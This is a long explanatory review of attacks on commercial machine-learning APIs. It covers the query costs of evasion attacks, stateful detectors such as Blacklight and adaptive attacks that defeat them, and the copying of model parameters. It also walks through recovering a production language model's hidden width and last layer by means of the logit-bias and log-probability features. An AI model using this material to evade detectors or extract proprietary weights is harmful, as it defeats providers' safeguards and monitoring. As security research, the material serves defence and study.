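A local model on a graphics processor can answer more than 100 queries a second, while a cloud service typically takes half a second to two seconds to answer one. A thousand queries sent one after another therefore take about 10 seconds locally and 8 to 33 minutes through an API. Wu and colleagues needed 120 hours to run their tests on 100 photographs.

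An attacker can save time by sending many queries at once, because providers spread requests over several computers. Google took 0.45 seconds to answer one query and 1.12 seconds to answer 20 sent together, or 0.06 seconds each. Imagga took 1.7 seconds for one and 22 seconds for 20, so sending them together saved little time. On DeepAPI, attacking several photographs in parallel cut the total time by a factor of about five without much change in the success rate.

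### Assumptions about what the attacker already has

*SoK*, Suya and colleagues' survey of 164 attacks, identifies other problems. Many papers give the attacker a surrogate trained on the same data as the target, or on data from the same source. This is easy in a laboratory, where researchers often train both models on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs. A commercial provider rarely reveals its training data, and its labels may be quite different from the surrogate's.

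An attacker is more likely to have many pictures that are only roughly similar to the provider's. The survey found no attack designed for that case, although Suya and colleagues consider it perhaps the most relevant one in practice. They also cite evidence that attacks can become much less successful when the attacker's data doesn't overlap with the provider's. A paper whose attacker downloads a ready-made surrogate may not mention that it assumes overlap, because the surrogate has already been trained on overlapping data.

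Unstated assumptions also make it easy to miss an unfair comparison, such as the one in which only the newer attack had a surrogate. Suya and colleagues also criticise reporting a single success rate, because some pictures and tasks are much harder to attack than others.

### How the service's answers change the result

To estimate a gradient from scores, an attacker compares scores that differ very little, so rounding can hide the difference. If two versions of a photograph score 66.4% and 65.9% for "dog", a service that reports whole percentages returns 66% for both. The attacker can make larger changes to the photograph until the rounded scores differ, but the gradient estimate then becomes less accurate.

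A provider can also replace its model without telling customers. An attack that takes a day might begin on one model and finish on another, and a picture that worked last month might fail today. This matters more to an attacker who wants to reuse the same picture than to one who needs to get past a filter once.

Success is harder to define when a service returns many labels. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) describes an attack on Google Cloud Vision that used 20 surrogate models and changed no pixel value by more than 12 on a 0–255 scale. The attack fooled the service on 91 of 100 photographs, with an average of 2.9 queries each. Google usually returned ten labels per photograph, and any change in the top label counted as a success, even if the correct label dropped to second place.

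Even with that lenient rule, the result is hard to reconcile with a general claim that black-box attacks fail on commercial services. An earlier paper, *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service* (2020), reports success rates above 90% on services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai with two queries per image. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) describes an attack on Google's service that also used surrogates and needed about 500 queries. The three attacks that Wu and colleagues tested start without a surrogate and learn only from the service's answers. Their results therefore cast doubt on pure query attacks but are weak evidence about attacks that rely mainly on a surrogate.

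### Noise and other crude changes

Some early tests used neither gradients nor surrogates. In *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise* (April 2017), Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran used the service's demonstration website to test pictures with added "impulse noise". This noise sets a given share of the colour values, chosen at random, to either 0 or 255, scattering bright and dark specks over the picture. They started with 5% noise and raised it by 5 percentage points at a time until none of the labels matched the original ones.

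Changing the service's labels for 100 ImageNet photographs took an average of 14.25% noise, and 35% was enough for every photograph. The service labelled a noisy teapot "Biology" and a noisy aeroplane "Bird". With noise added in steps of 5%, the average is about three noisy versions per photograph, or four queries including the original. For 40 portraits, an average of 23.8% noise stopped the service from detecting faces. In another example, the service could no longer find any text in a noisy picture that people could still read easily.

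This is a stricter test than changing the top label, but the noise is plainly visible. That may not matter to someone who wants to get a banned picture past a filter, because viewers can still tell what the picture shows. It would matter if a person also checks the picture. Smoothing out the noise is also a simple remedy for the provider. When Hosseini and colleagues did this before submitting the pictures, Google's service returned mostly the same labels as for the originals.

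Other researchers found similar weaknesses in services that detect particular kinds of content. *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019) describes four attacks, including simple image processing and changes to single pixels, that got past detectors on the major cloud platforms. Some succeeded almost every time with at most a few thousand queries. *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations* (2019) cites work in which researchers got explicit pictures past a detector by moving pixels around, without changing the pixels' values or making the pictures less explicit.

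### What one successful picture costs

An attacker pays for failed attempts as well as successful ones, so the cost of one success is:

cost per success = queries per picture × price per query ÷ success rate

The table applies this formula to four of the attacks, assuming a price of $1 per 1,000 queries. The last column assumes one answer per second and no parallel queries. The label-only attack is the one Ilyas and colleagues tested on a laboratory model.

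| Attack | Queries per picture | Success rate | Queries per success | Cost per success | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, Google Cloud Vision | 3.9 | 100% | 3.9 | 0.4 cents | 4 seconds |
| 20 surrogates, Google Cloud Vision | 2.9 | 91% | 3.2 | 0.3 cents | 3 seconds |
| SimBA, DeepAPI | about 1,000 | about 5% | 20,000 | $20 | 5.6 hours |
| Label only, laboratory model | 2.7 million | 90% | 3 million | $3,000 | 35 days |

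The tests had different targets and definitions of success, so the rows do not rank the methods. The label-only attack also had the hardest task, since it had to produce one particular wrong label with a small alteration. But the costs differ by a factor of almost a million, so doubling or halving the assumed price would hardly affect an attacker's choice. At $2.40 per 1,000 queries, the price Ilyas and colleagues quoted for Clarifai, the noise attack still costs only about a cent.

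Query fees are only part of an attack's cost, which also includes the labour of collecting surrogate models, writing the program and working out why it fails. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the papers that four leading security conferences accepted between 2019 and 2021. Of the 88 on attacks on machine learning and defences against them, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none included the cost of labour.

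A 2021 contest shows that query counts are a poor measure of effort. Entrants had to get phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords, past a detector they couldn't inspect. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, both teams relied only on their knowledge of the field.

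### What real attackers do

Apruzzese and colleagues also looked for evidence that criminals use the methods in research papers. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI systems, and found no incidents caused by adversarial examples. A security company then gave them data from its deployed phishing detector, which had returned uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages in July 2022 alone.

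Most of those pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers examined a small number of the others and found tricks that attackers have known for decades. They published screenshots of 100 evasive pages on the website for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*.

This evidence suggests that simple tricks are common, but it can't rule out more sophisticated attacks. The incident database contains only what somebody noticed and reported. The phishing sample contains only pages that left the detector unsure, so it would miss adversarial pages that made the detector confidently wrong, as good adversarial examples can. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude in their slides that they "cannot prove" (yet) whether real attackers compute gradients.

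Their stronger argument is that in real systems the model is only one component. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, each of which combines machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning models at the bottom. A spammer has to get past every layer and doesn't learn the verdict immediately, which makes it hard to tell which change helped. A commercial vision API is more exposed because it answers each query promptly, as its paying customers expect.

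Studies from 2025 and 2026 continue this debate for other detectors. The attack in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses gradients to pick promising changes, then tests many candidates. Testing more candidates made the attack more effective, but with diminishing returns. The paper concedes that a real attacker might skip the gradients and try random changes instead. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) studies systems that detect network intrusions. It argues that blind changes are the most practical attack because outsiders aren't meant to query such systems. That argument does not apply to an API whose provider sells queries to anyone with an account.

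The tests of commercial image services described above date from 2017 to 2022, and their success rates may not hold for the models that providers sell now. The tested services also return labels, so the results are weak evidence about multimodal language models that companies use to moderate pictures.

### How much access outsiders get

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could do with their systems. Of the respondents, 34.6% reported the outsider access needed for black-box evasion, but only 4.1% reported the access needed for a white-box attack. Another 7.4% let outsiders submit inputs but not see the results, so an attacker has little choice but to prepare an adversarial example on another model and hope that it transfers.

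The table compares the number of queries that outsiders could make with the number that 11 published black-box evasion attacks needed.

| Queries | Respondents who allow this many | Attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | – |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

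Most of the attacks fall in the query range that respondents reported least often, apart from the 1.1% who allow more than 100,000 queries. Grosse and colleagues suggest that this may be because researchers have tried to reduce the number of queries. An attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows a million, so the mismatch is less reassuring for defenders than it looks. In total, about 29% of respondents allow at least 100 queries, which is enough for at least some of those eight attacks.

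The researchers recruited respondents in 2023 through social media, personal contacts and online AI communities, and each respondent described one project. Many of these projects were not services for sale. Companies that sell predictions through an API must let outsiders send queries and see the answers, so the overall percentages probably understate how exposed these companies are.

### Who has reason to send thousands of queries

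Someone who wants to post banned pictures in bulk gains little from an attack that needs many queries. Any wrong answer from the service is enough, viewers will tolerate some noise, and each picture is worth little. Making visible changes or using a set of downloaded surrogate models is cheaper, and sending only a few queries per picture also makes the account less likely to be closed for suspicious activity.

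Sending thousands of queries makes more sense for an attacker who needs one particular wrong answer, must keep the alteration too small for a human checker to notice, and has no surrogate that resembles the target. The target must also be worth the cost, and the service must answer each query promptly. For example, a forger might need an image service to recognise a particular brand in a picture that a person will also inspect. If the classifier runs on the attacker's own device, queries cost almost nothing and no provider can cut them off, so even the label-only attack becomes affordable.

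A provider testing its own service has more reason than most criminals to use these methods. Its testers don't pay the listed price or risk losing an account, and they need to find weaknesses that a cheap attack would miss.

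## Can a provider recognise an attack from its sequence of queries?

Most of the 2.7 million queries in Ilyas and colleagues' label-only attack were slight variations on one picture. A provider has no reason to suspect any of these queries when checking each one separately, but it can notice how similar they are if it keeps a record of earlier queries. Researchers call this stateful detection, where the "state" is the record.

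*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes the parts that stateful defences share. The defence reduces each queried image to a compact description and measures how close it is to the nearest stored descriptions of past queries. If they are too close, the service rejects the query or bans the account. Otherwise the classifier answers as usual.

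### How Blacklight compares pictures

Li, Shan and colleagues (2022), in *Blacklight*, ran eight query-based attacks and measured the average distance between one query and the next. It was 20 to 380 times smaller than the distance between two harmless pictures chosen at random. A provider could in principle find such near-copies by comparing every pixel, but checking one picture against a million earlier ones took 23 minutes on the researchers' server. Their defence, Blacklight, compares short fingerprints instead:

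1. It rounds the colour values, which run from 0 to 255, by dividing each by 50 and dropping the remainder. Values of 110 and 120 both become 2, so most small changes disappear. Before rounding, it shifts each value by a secret random amount, called a salt, so that outsiders can't tell where one step ends and the next begins.
2. It lays the rounded values out in a single row and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, which give 3,053 overlapping runs.
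3. It puts each run through a one-way hash function, which produces a large, random-looking number. The same run always produces the same number, but the number doesn't reveal the run.
4. It keeps the 50 largest numbers as the picture's fingerprint.
5. It looks for earlier fingerprints that contain the same numbers. If any of them shares more than 25 of the 50, Blacklight flags the new query.

If an attacker changes one colour value enough to survive the rounding, only the 20 runs that contain it will change, out of 3,053. The old and new fingerprints will therefore usually share almost all their numbers, while the fingerprints of two unrelated pictures share very few.

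### Detection and false alarms

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on four image-classification tasks and gave each attack up to 100,000 queries to produce a particular wrong label. Blacklight detected every attempt, and no attack succeeded when Blacklight rejected the queries it had flagged. The table shows the results on ImageNet photographs for four attacks from earlier sections.

| Attack | Success without Blacklight | Queries answered before first detection (average) | Share of attack queries detected | Success with Blacklight |
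|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, with scores | 99% | 2 | 99.4% | 0% |
| Ilyas and colleagues, label only | 20% | 2 | 98.2% | 0% |
| Boundary Attack | 74% | 42 | 95.1% | 0% |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 99% | 7 | 98.7% | 0% |

On the three tasks with smaller images, Blacklight detected only about 64% of the Boundary Attack's queries, but that was enough to stop the attack. A version of Blacklight for text detected all three attacks tested on a film-review classifier.

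Blacklight flagged fewer than 0.1% of the harmless pictures in the standard test sets. The rate was higher for pictures that resemble each other. Li and colleagues collected 80,000 Flickr photographs for each of 20 search words, such as "teapot", and Blacklight flagged an average of 0.37% of them. It also flagged 1.74% of more than half a million frames from YouTube videos. Li and colleagues had removed exact duplicates from both collections, although real customers sometimes send the same file twice. A provider could let exact repeats through, since an attacker learns nothing from getting the same answer again.

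Even a low false-alarm rate can affect many people on a large service. Li and colleagues cite 300 million images a day for Facebook's moderation systems. At a rate of 0.37%, Blacklight would reject about 1.1 million harmless images a day. This is one reason Li and colleagues prefer rejecting a query to banning the account, since a ban would punish a wrongly flagged customer much more.

### Where to set the threshold

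The threshold is the number of matches above which the defence flags a query. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens when a provider changes the threshold.

| New query | Matches with the closest earlier query, out of 50 | Threshold 15 | Threshold 25 | Threshold 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated photograph | 0 | Answered | Answered | Answered |
| Next photograph in a burst | 18 | Rejected | Answered | Answered |
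| Attacker who makes larger changes | 22 | Rejected | Answered | Answered |
| Next frame of a video | 31 | Rejected | Rejected | Answered |
| Ordinary attacker | 47 | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

A threshold of 15 stops both attackers but also blocks customers who send bursts or video. A threshold of 35 lets those customers through but misses the attacker who makes larger changes. No threshold can block that attacker without also blocking customers who send video, because successive video frames are more alike than the attacker's queries.

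Li and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they let attackers alter images three times as much as usual. With a threshold of 25, Blacklight detected 55% of HopSkipJumpAttack attempts on small images. Lowering the threshold to 15 raised detection to 80% but also raised false positives from 0.0% to 0.74%. Each detection figure comes from only 20 attempts.

The trade-off between catching attacks and sparing harmless queries was sharper when Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, mixed attack queries with ImageNet photographs and camera stills. With its recommended settings, Blacklight caught an average of 91% of attack queries, but 42% of the queries it flagged were harmless. When they retuned it, it flagged no harmless queries but caught only 54% of attack queries. The 42% is a share of flagged queries, so it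 isn't comparable with the 1.74% above, which is a share of all harmless queries. The paper also words its definitions inconsistently, so the difference between the two settings is more informative than the exact percentages.

### Many accounts and one shared store

An earlier defence, by Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, kept a separate record of each account's queries and banned any account that sent too many similar ones. Li and colleagues tested it against an attacker who opened a new account after every ban. The attacker got all 322 answers the attack needed, and six queries were rejected. Language-model providers face the same problem with networks of fraudulent accounts.

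Blacklight keeps one store of queries for all accounts, so switching accounts doesn't help an attacker. A shared store is practical only if searching it is fast. With a million stored queries, the earlier defence took 12 seconds to check one small picture. Blacklight took 4 to 8 milliseconds, while classifying the picture took 50 milliseconds.

A million fingerprints take up about 2 gigabytes, so a service that receives 300 million images a day would need about 600 gigabytes to store each day's fingerprints. Li and colleagues assume the provider deletes the stored fingerprints every day or two. An attacker could stop at each rejection and resume after the next deletion, but with daily deletions the fastest attack they tested would take 1,092 days.

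The store contains hashes, so the provider doesn't have to keep customers' pictures. A thief who had both the store and the secret salt could still check whether someone had submitted a particular picture. Sharing the store between customers also leaks a little information. If the service rejects the first picture from a new account, the account's owner can infer that somebody else recently sent a very similar one.

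### Attackers who adapt

Li and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how Blacklight worked, including some who knew most of its settings. Those who did know the settings could avoid detection, but only by changing each query so much that the answers no longer helped them find an adversarial example.

Feng and colleagues showed that attackers could do both. They adapted six existing attacks and tested them against Blacklight and three other stateful defences. The attackers did not need to know which defence they faced, or whether there was one. The original attacks had succeeded close to 0% of the time against the best of the defences. The best adapted attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time against each of the four, on several datasets and with a number of queries the researchers consider practical.

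These attacks work because a rejection reveals that the new query was too similar to an earlier one, and an answer reveals that it wasn't. With enough of both, an attacker can estimate the defence's similarity threshold. Feng and colleagues tried several changes to the defences, but the attacks still had high success rates.

A provider could try to hide its rejections by returning false answers. Li and colleagues decided against this because inventing convincing answers takes more computation and record-keeping, and the provider must avoid accidentally giving a correct one. False answers would also be worse for honest customers. Someone whose video frame set off a false alarm would get a wrong label without knowing it, whereas after an error message they would know to try again or complain.

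Work from 2026 has found further weaknesses in Blacklight. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports an attack that Blacklight never detected. Lee and colleagues also evaded it by exploiting its quick comparison, which can treat two pictures as different even when they are close enough to be useful to an attacker.

Their own defence adds a second check. It groups similar queries, using a looser threshold than Blacklight would need on its own, then examines how the confidence score changes within each group. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so the score for the original label might go from 66% to 64%, 61% and 57%. Stills from a fixed camera might score 66%, 63%, 67% and 65%, with no trend. Once a group contains at least 15 queries, the defence applies a standard statistical test for whether successive scores are related.

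In the ImageNet test with camera stills, this defence caught almost all the attack queries, and only 6% of the queries it flagged were harmless. But the researchers had shuffled the stills, which would remove any trend in their scores. In a second test, which kept the stills in order, the defence flagged none of 100 sequences. That is better evidence that it rarely flags harmless queries, although a camera filming an approaching lorry might well produce a steady trend, which the defence could flag.

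Lee and colleagues report that their defence also withstands the adaptive method of Feng and colleagues. Blacklight had passed its developers' own tests against adaptive attackers too, so researchers who are trying to break Lee and colleagues' defence need to confirm the result.

Stateful detection can't stop an attacker who prepares an adversarial example on a surrogate and submits it once, because the provider has no earlier query to compare it with. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest combining Blacklight with adversarial training. In a test on small images, the combination stopped the one surrogate attack they tried.

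### When a flagged query costs more

A moderation service can also penalise attackers without comparing their queries. If someone uploads a banned picture and the classifier recognises it, the platform may restrict or close the account. If the classifier lets the picture through, the attacker pays almost nothing. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore calculate the cost of an attack as:

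cost = all queries × basic cost per query + flagged queries × extra cost per flagged query

"Flagged" here means that the classifier recognised the content as banned, whether or not the query resembled an earlier one. The researchers counted flagged queries in existing attacks on an ImageNet classifier, treating the label the attacker wanted to escape as the banned one. The last column below assumes a basic cost of $1 per 1,000 queries and an invented penalty of $1 per flagged query. OPT and Sign-OPT are two other label-only attacks.

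| Attack | Median queries | Flagged queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) | $4,985 |
| Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) | $3,848 |
| Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) | $1,531 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 1,752 | 953 (54%) | $955 |

The basic cost is less than $10 in every row, so penalties make up almost all of the total cost. OPT sends more than twice as many queries as the Boundary Attack but costs only about 30% more. Debenedetti and colleagues recommend that papers report both the total number of queries and the number flagged, so that readers can apply the costs of a particular service. For an ordinary image-labelling API, where no label is forbidden, the total number of queries may be enough.

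The researchers also designed attacks that trigger 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries, usually by sending more queries that pass. One of these, based on an attack called RayS, fooled a commercial detector of sexual images with 2.2 times fewer flagged queries than RayS itself.

Their version of HopSkipJumpAttack had a much worse trade-off. It reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but multiplied the others by 350 to 1,400. If we apply the low end of both ranges to the table, the attacker would avoid about 320 flagged queries by sending about 279,000 extra ones, or nearly 900 for each one avoided. That might be worthwhile if a flagged query can get an account closed, but not if the service only refuses the upload. The extra queries would also give a stateful defence many more near-copies to detect.

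## Can a model's parameters be recovered through its API?

A defence that looks for near-copies of earlier queries does little to stop someone from copying a simple model, because random, unrelated inputs are enough to copy it. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) worked out how few inputs an attacker needs. They tested their methods on Amazon's prediction service and on BigML, which also trained models on customers' data.

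A customer who has a copy of the model no longer needs to pay for predictions. They can also search the copy for traces of the training data or use it as a surrogate to prepare evasion attacks.

### Solving for the weights

Amazon's classifiers used logistic regression. This linear method adds a constant, b, to a weighted sum of the d numbers in the input, x, and converts the total into a probability, p. Reversing that conversion gives:

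log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

Here w·x is the weighted sum. The attacker chooses x and the service returns p, so each answer gives an equation whose only unknowns are the d weights and b. The attacker can therefore find all of them with d + 1 queries, as long as no query repeats information the others already give. Random inputs almost always meet that condition.

Suppose a model has weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of 0.5, and the attacker knows only that it takes two numbers.

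| Input | Probability returned | log(p / (1 − p)) | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | first weight = 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | second weight = −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 |

After three queries, the attacker knows the whole model and can calculate its answer to any input without paying. Tramèr and colleagues copied models trained on a range of data sets, using 41 queries on average and 113 at most. At Google's minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, each copy would have cost less than 10 cents. The number of queries depends on how many numbers the model takes as input, not on how much data it was trained on.

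A model that chooses among several labels has a separate set of weights for each. With ten labels and 64 inputs, it has 10 × 65 = 650 parameters. The equations are no longer linear, but a computer can solve them by adjusting a guess until it reproduces the model's answers, much as in training. For the models of this kind that Tramèr and colleagues tested, one query per parameter was enough for a perfect copy.

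Small neural networks took more queries to copy. Copying one with 2,225 parameters took 11,125 queries, after which the copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs. The adjustment process can also stop at a copy that is close to the original but not identical.

### Tests on Amazon and BigML

Tramèr and colleagues attacked only models they had trained in their own accounts. Copying a digit classifier on Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost 7 cents. A model that predicted people's income was harder to copy because Amazon sorted each numeric input into a range, such as an age bracket, and gave each range its own weight. They found the edges of the ranges by changing one number at a time until the score jumped.

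Amazon also accepted incomplete inputs and treated the missing values as zero. The researchers could therefore send a single value and solve for its weight separately from the others. Copying the income model took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents, and the copy matched the original on every input they tested.

BigML let customers charge each other for predictions from decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of tests. The tests might be whether an item's size is above 40, then whether it is above 60, then what colour it is. Each path through the tests ends at a "leaf" with a label and a confidence score. A tree has no smooth formula to solve, but the score often differs from leaf to leaf, so an attacker can use it to recognise which leaf an input reached.

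To copy a decision tree, an attacker might start with a red item of size 50, then try sizes 0 and 100. If the scores differ, the attacker can repeatedly halve the intervals between these sizes to find where the score changes, say at 40 and 60. The attacker then tries other colours and repeats the process from every new leaf. Tramèr and colleagues used this method to recover an exact copy of a 26-leaf credit-rating tree in 1,722 queries.

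A faster version of the attack took 1,150 queries and about ten and a half minutes. It first sent a blank input, for which BigML returned the prediction stored at the tree's first question, then filled in one value at a time to find which question came next. At a fixed price per prediction, anyone who wanted more than 1,150 predictions would save money by copying the tree first.

### Rounded scores and labels alone

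If the service in the two-weight example rounded its probabilities to one decimal place, it would return 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4. Solving the same equations would give weights of about 1.8 and −0.8, and a constant of 0.4. This copy is close to the original but would mislabel some inputs near the boundary between the two labels.

The attacker can get around the rounding with more queries. If they raise the first number slowly from zero, the rounded answer changes from 0.6 to 0.7 when the true probability reaches 0.65, at an input of about 0.06. It changes from 0.7 to 0.8 when the true probability reaches 0.75, at an input of about 0.30. The attacker now has two nearly exact equations and can solve them to find that the first weight is 2.

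In tests by Tramèr and colleagues, rounding confidence scores to four or five decimal places did not protect logistic regression models with several labels. Rounding to two or three places made the copies worse, but they were still much better than copies made from labels alone. Rounding protected decision trees more because it gave different leaves the same score. For most of the trees that assigned labels, rounding to three or four places severely disrupted the attack.

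A service that returns only labels in effect rounds its scores to 0 or 1. An attacker can still search for inputs where the label changes, such as (0, 0.5) and (−0.25, 0) in the example. These points determine the boundary, but weights of 4 and −2 with a constant of 1 would produce the same boundary. The attacker can therefore predict every label but can't recover the confidence scores.

For models with two labels, an older label-only method needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving equations. Tramèr and colleagues needed 827 with a method that repeatedly trained a copy and queried the API on the inputs the copy classified with the least confidence. Their copies matched more than 99% of the original models' labels. For models with several labels, the average rose to 26,000 queries, 100 times as many as when the API also returned scores. Copies of small neural networks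 still differed somewhat from the originals after 108,200 queries, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted that copying such a network would be cheaper than paying for its predictions.

### Commercial classifiers from 2020 to 2022

Nobody can solve equations like these for the much larger networks behind modern image services, but an attacker can still train a surrogate on a service's answers. Liang, Li and colleagues (2023) did this in *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* to commercial services that recognise emotions in faces or text. After about 12,000 queries on one collection of faces, their surrogates matched the answers of Microsoft's service about 84% of the time and those of Amazon's about 64% of the time.

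One study tested whether copying had become harder, using an archive of more than 1.7 million queries that other researchers had sent to commercial services between 2020 and 2022. It trained copies on each year's answers. Between 2020 and 2021, the copies' agreement with Microsoft's service rose by 5.9 percentage points on one collection of faces, while their agreement with Amazon's text service fell by 2.4 points.

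Neither change is good evidence about defences. Microsoft's service had also become 3 points more accurate on the same faces, which suggests the company had updated its model and the new one was easier to imitate. Amazon's service changed its answer for about 17% of the texts, so its model had probably changed too. The archive recorded only the highest score for each query, so the researchers had to fill in the others by assuming they were equal. They found no clear trend and suspected that most of the companies had not added specific defences.

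Google's face service returned one of five phrases, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", instead of a number. When Liang and colleagues made Amazon's scores equally coarse, the copy's agreement with Amazon's service fell by an average of only 1.7 points. On Face++, another commercial service, the effect was mixed. An attacker who solves equations for a model's parameters needs precise scores, but one who trains a copy on thousands of answers apparently does not.

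Several techniques for saving queries that had worked well in laboratories helped little or even made the copies worse. Starting from a publicly available language model helped much more, raising agreement between the copy and Amazon's text service from 36% to 85%. Copying therefore gets easier as better public models appear, even if the provider changes nothing.

### The last layer of a language model

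Earlier researchers had recovered exact parameters from small neural networks by changing the inputs very slightly and measuring the effect. That doesn't work on words, and language models are much larger and more complicated. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, therefore started at the output layer.

The earlier layers of a language model turn the prompt into a list of numbers called a hidden vector, whose length is the model's hidden width. The last layer uses this vector to give each possible next token a score, called a logit. It has one row of weights for each token, and it computes the token's logit by multiplying each weight in the row by the matching entry in the hidden vector and adding the results. There are far more tokens than entries in the hidden vector. One version of Meta's LLaMA, for example, has 32,000 tokens and a hidden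 width of 4,096.

The table below shows a model with four tokens and a hidden width of two. The attacker sees only the last three columns.

| Token | Row of weights (secret) | Logits for prompt A | Logits for prompt B | Logits for prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | (1, −1) | −1 | 1 | −3 |

The hidden vectors, which are also secret, are (1, 2) for prompt A, (2, 1) for B and (0, 3) for C. Each answer contains four numbers, but answer C is exactly twice answer A, minus answer B. The answer to any other prompt will also be some combination of answers A and B, so the attacker can conclude that the hidden width is two.

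With a real model, the attacker collects answers until new ones add nothing that the earlier ones didn't contain. Computers round their calculations, so no answer is an exact combination of others. Carlini and colleagues therefore used a standard calculation to measure how much each independent direction contributes to the answers, and looked for the point where the contributions suddenly shrink. On five of six open models, they found a width within one of the true value. On the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768 because the model's answers use only 757 dimensions.

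The answers also reveal the last layer, though not its exact numbers. If the attacker writes answers A and B side by side, the four tokens have the rows (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 3) and (−1, 1). These are the secret rows multiplied by a two-by-two table of numbers that the attacker doesn't know. A model with these rows and suitably adjusted hidden vectors would give exactly the same answers, so no number of queries can show which version the provider uses. Researchers call this recovering the layer "up to a linear transformation".

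The attacker learns nothing about the earlier layers, which turn a prompt into a hidden vector. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the last layer has about 131 million parameters (32,000 × 4,096), roughly 2% of the model, and can't generate text on its own. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the layer before it, and no immediate practical consequence of learning the last layer.

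### Getting the logits from the API

No commercial API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned logits. OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. Its logit bias setting also let customers add a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of up to 300 tokens, for example to stop a word from appearing. An attacker could combine the two features to find every logit.

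Suppose an API returns only the two most likely tokens with their log-probabilities, and an attacker wants the logit of token 4 for prompt A. The logits of tokens 1 to 4 are 1, 2, 3 and −1, so the API doesn't return token 4. The attacker adds 10 to its logit, raising it to 9, and the API now returns tokens 4 and 3. Their log-probabilities differ by 6, the same as their logits, because converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same amount from each. The attacker subtracts the added 10 and learns that token 4's logit is 4 below token 3's. The attacker can find the other tokens' logits relative to token 3 in the same way.

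If the API returns five log-probabilities per answer, the attacker uses one as a reference and learns four logits from each query. Recovering the logits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 25,000 queries for one prompt, and the attacker needs to do this for at least as many prompts as the model's hidden width. Finding the width alone takes fewer queries because the attacker needs the logits of only slightly more tokens than the width.

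With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tested five of its models that were on sale in January 2024. OpenAI confirmed that every width they found was correct.

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
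| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers recovered the last layer only for ada and babbage, and later deleted the data. They did not attempt this for the other three models, to keep the weights secure. The paper's headline estimate of under $2,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo is for the cheaper of the two versions in the table.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently discovered the same weakness. They collected nearly 6,000 full answers from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo and found that the contributions shrank between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the width was 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and faulty answers would make the width look larger than it is.

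Both the guess and their suggestion that the model had about 7 billion active parameters are uncertain. One of the OpenAI widths that Carlini and colleagues confirmed, 1,536, is not a power of two.

### Detecting a changed model

Finlayson and colleagues also pointed out that customers could use the same method to check whether a provider has retrained its whole model. In the four-token example, the third logit is always the sum of the first two, and the fourth is always their difference. These relationships remain even if the provider changes the logits by editing a hidden instruction that it adds to every prompt. They break if it retrains the whole model, because that changes the last layer.

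A customer who tracks both can therefore distinguish some kinds of update:

- If neither the logits nor the relationships have changed, the provider has probably not updated the model.
- If only the logits have changed, the provider has changed a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model without touching the last layer.
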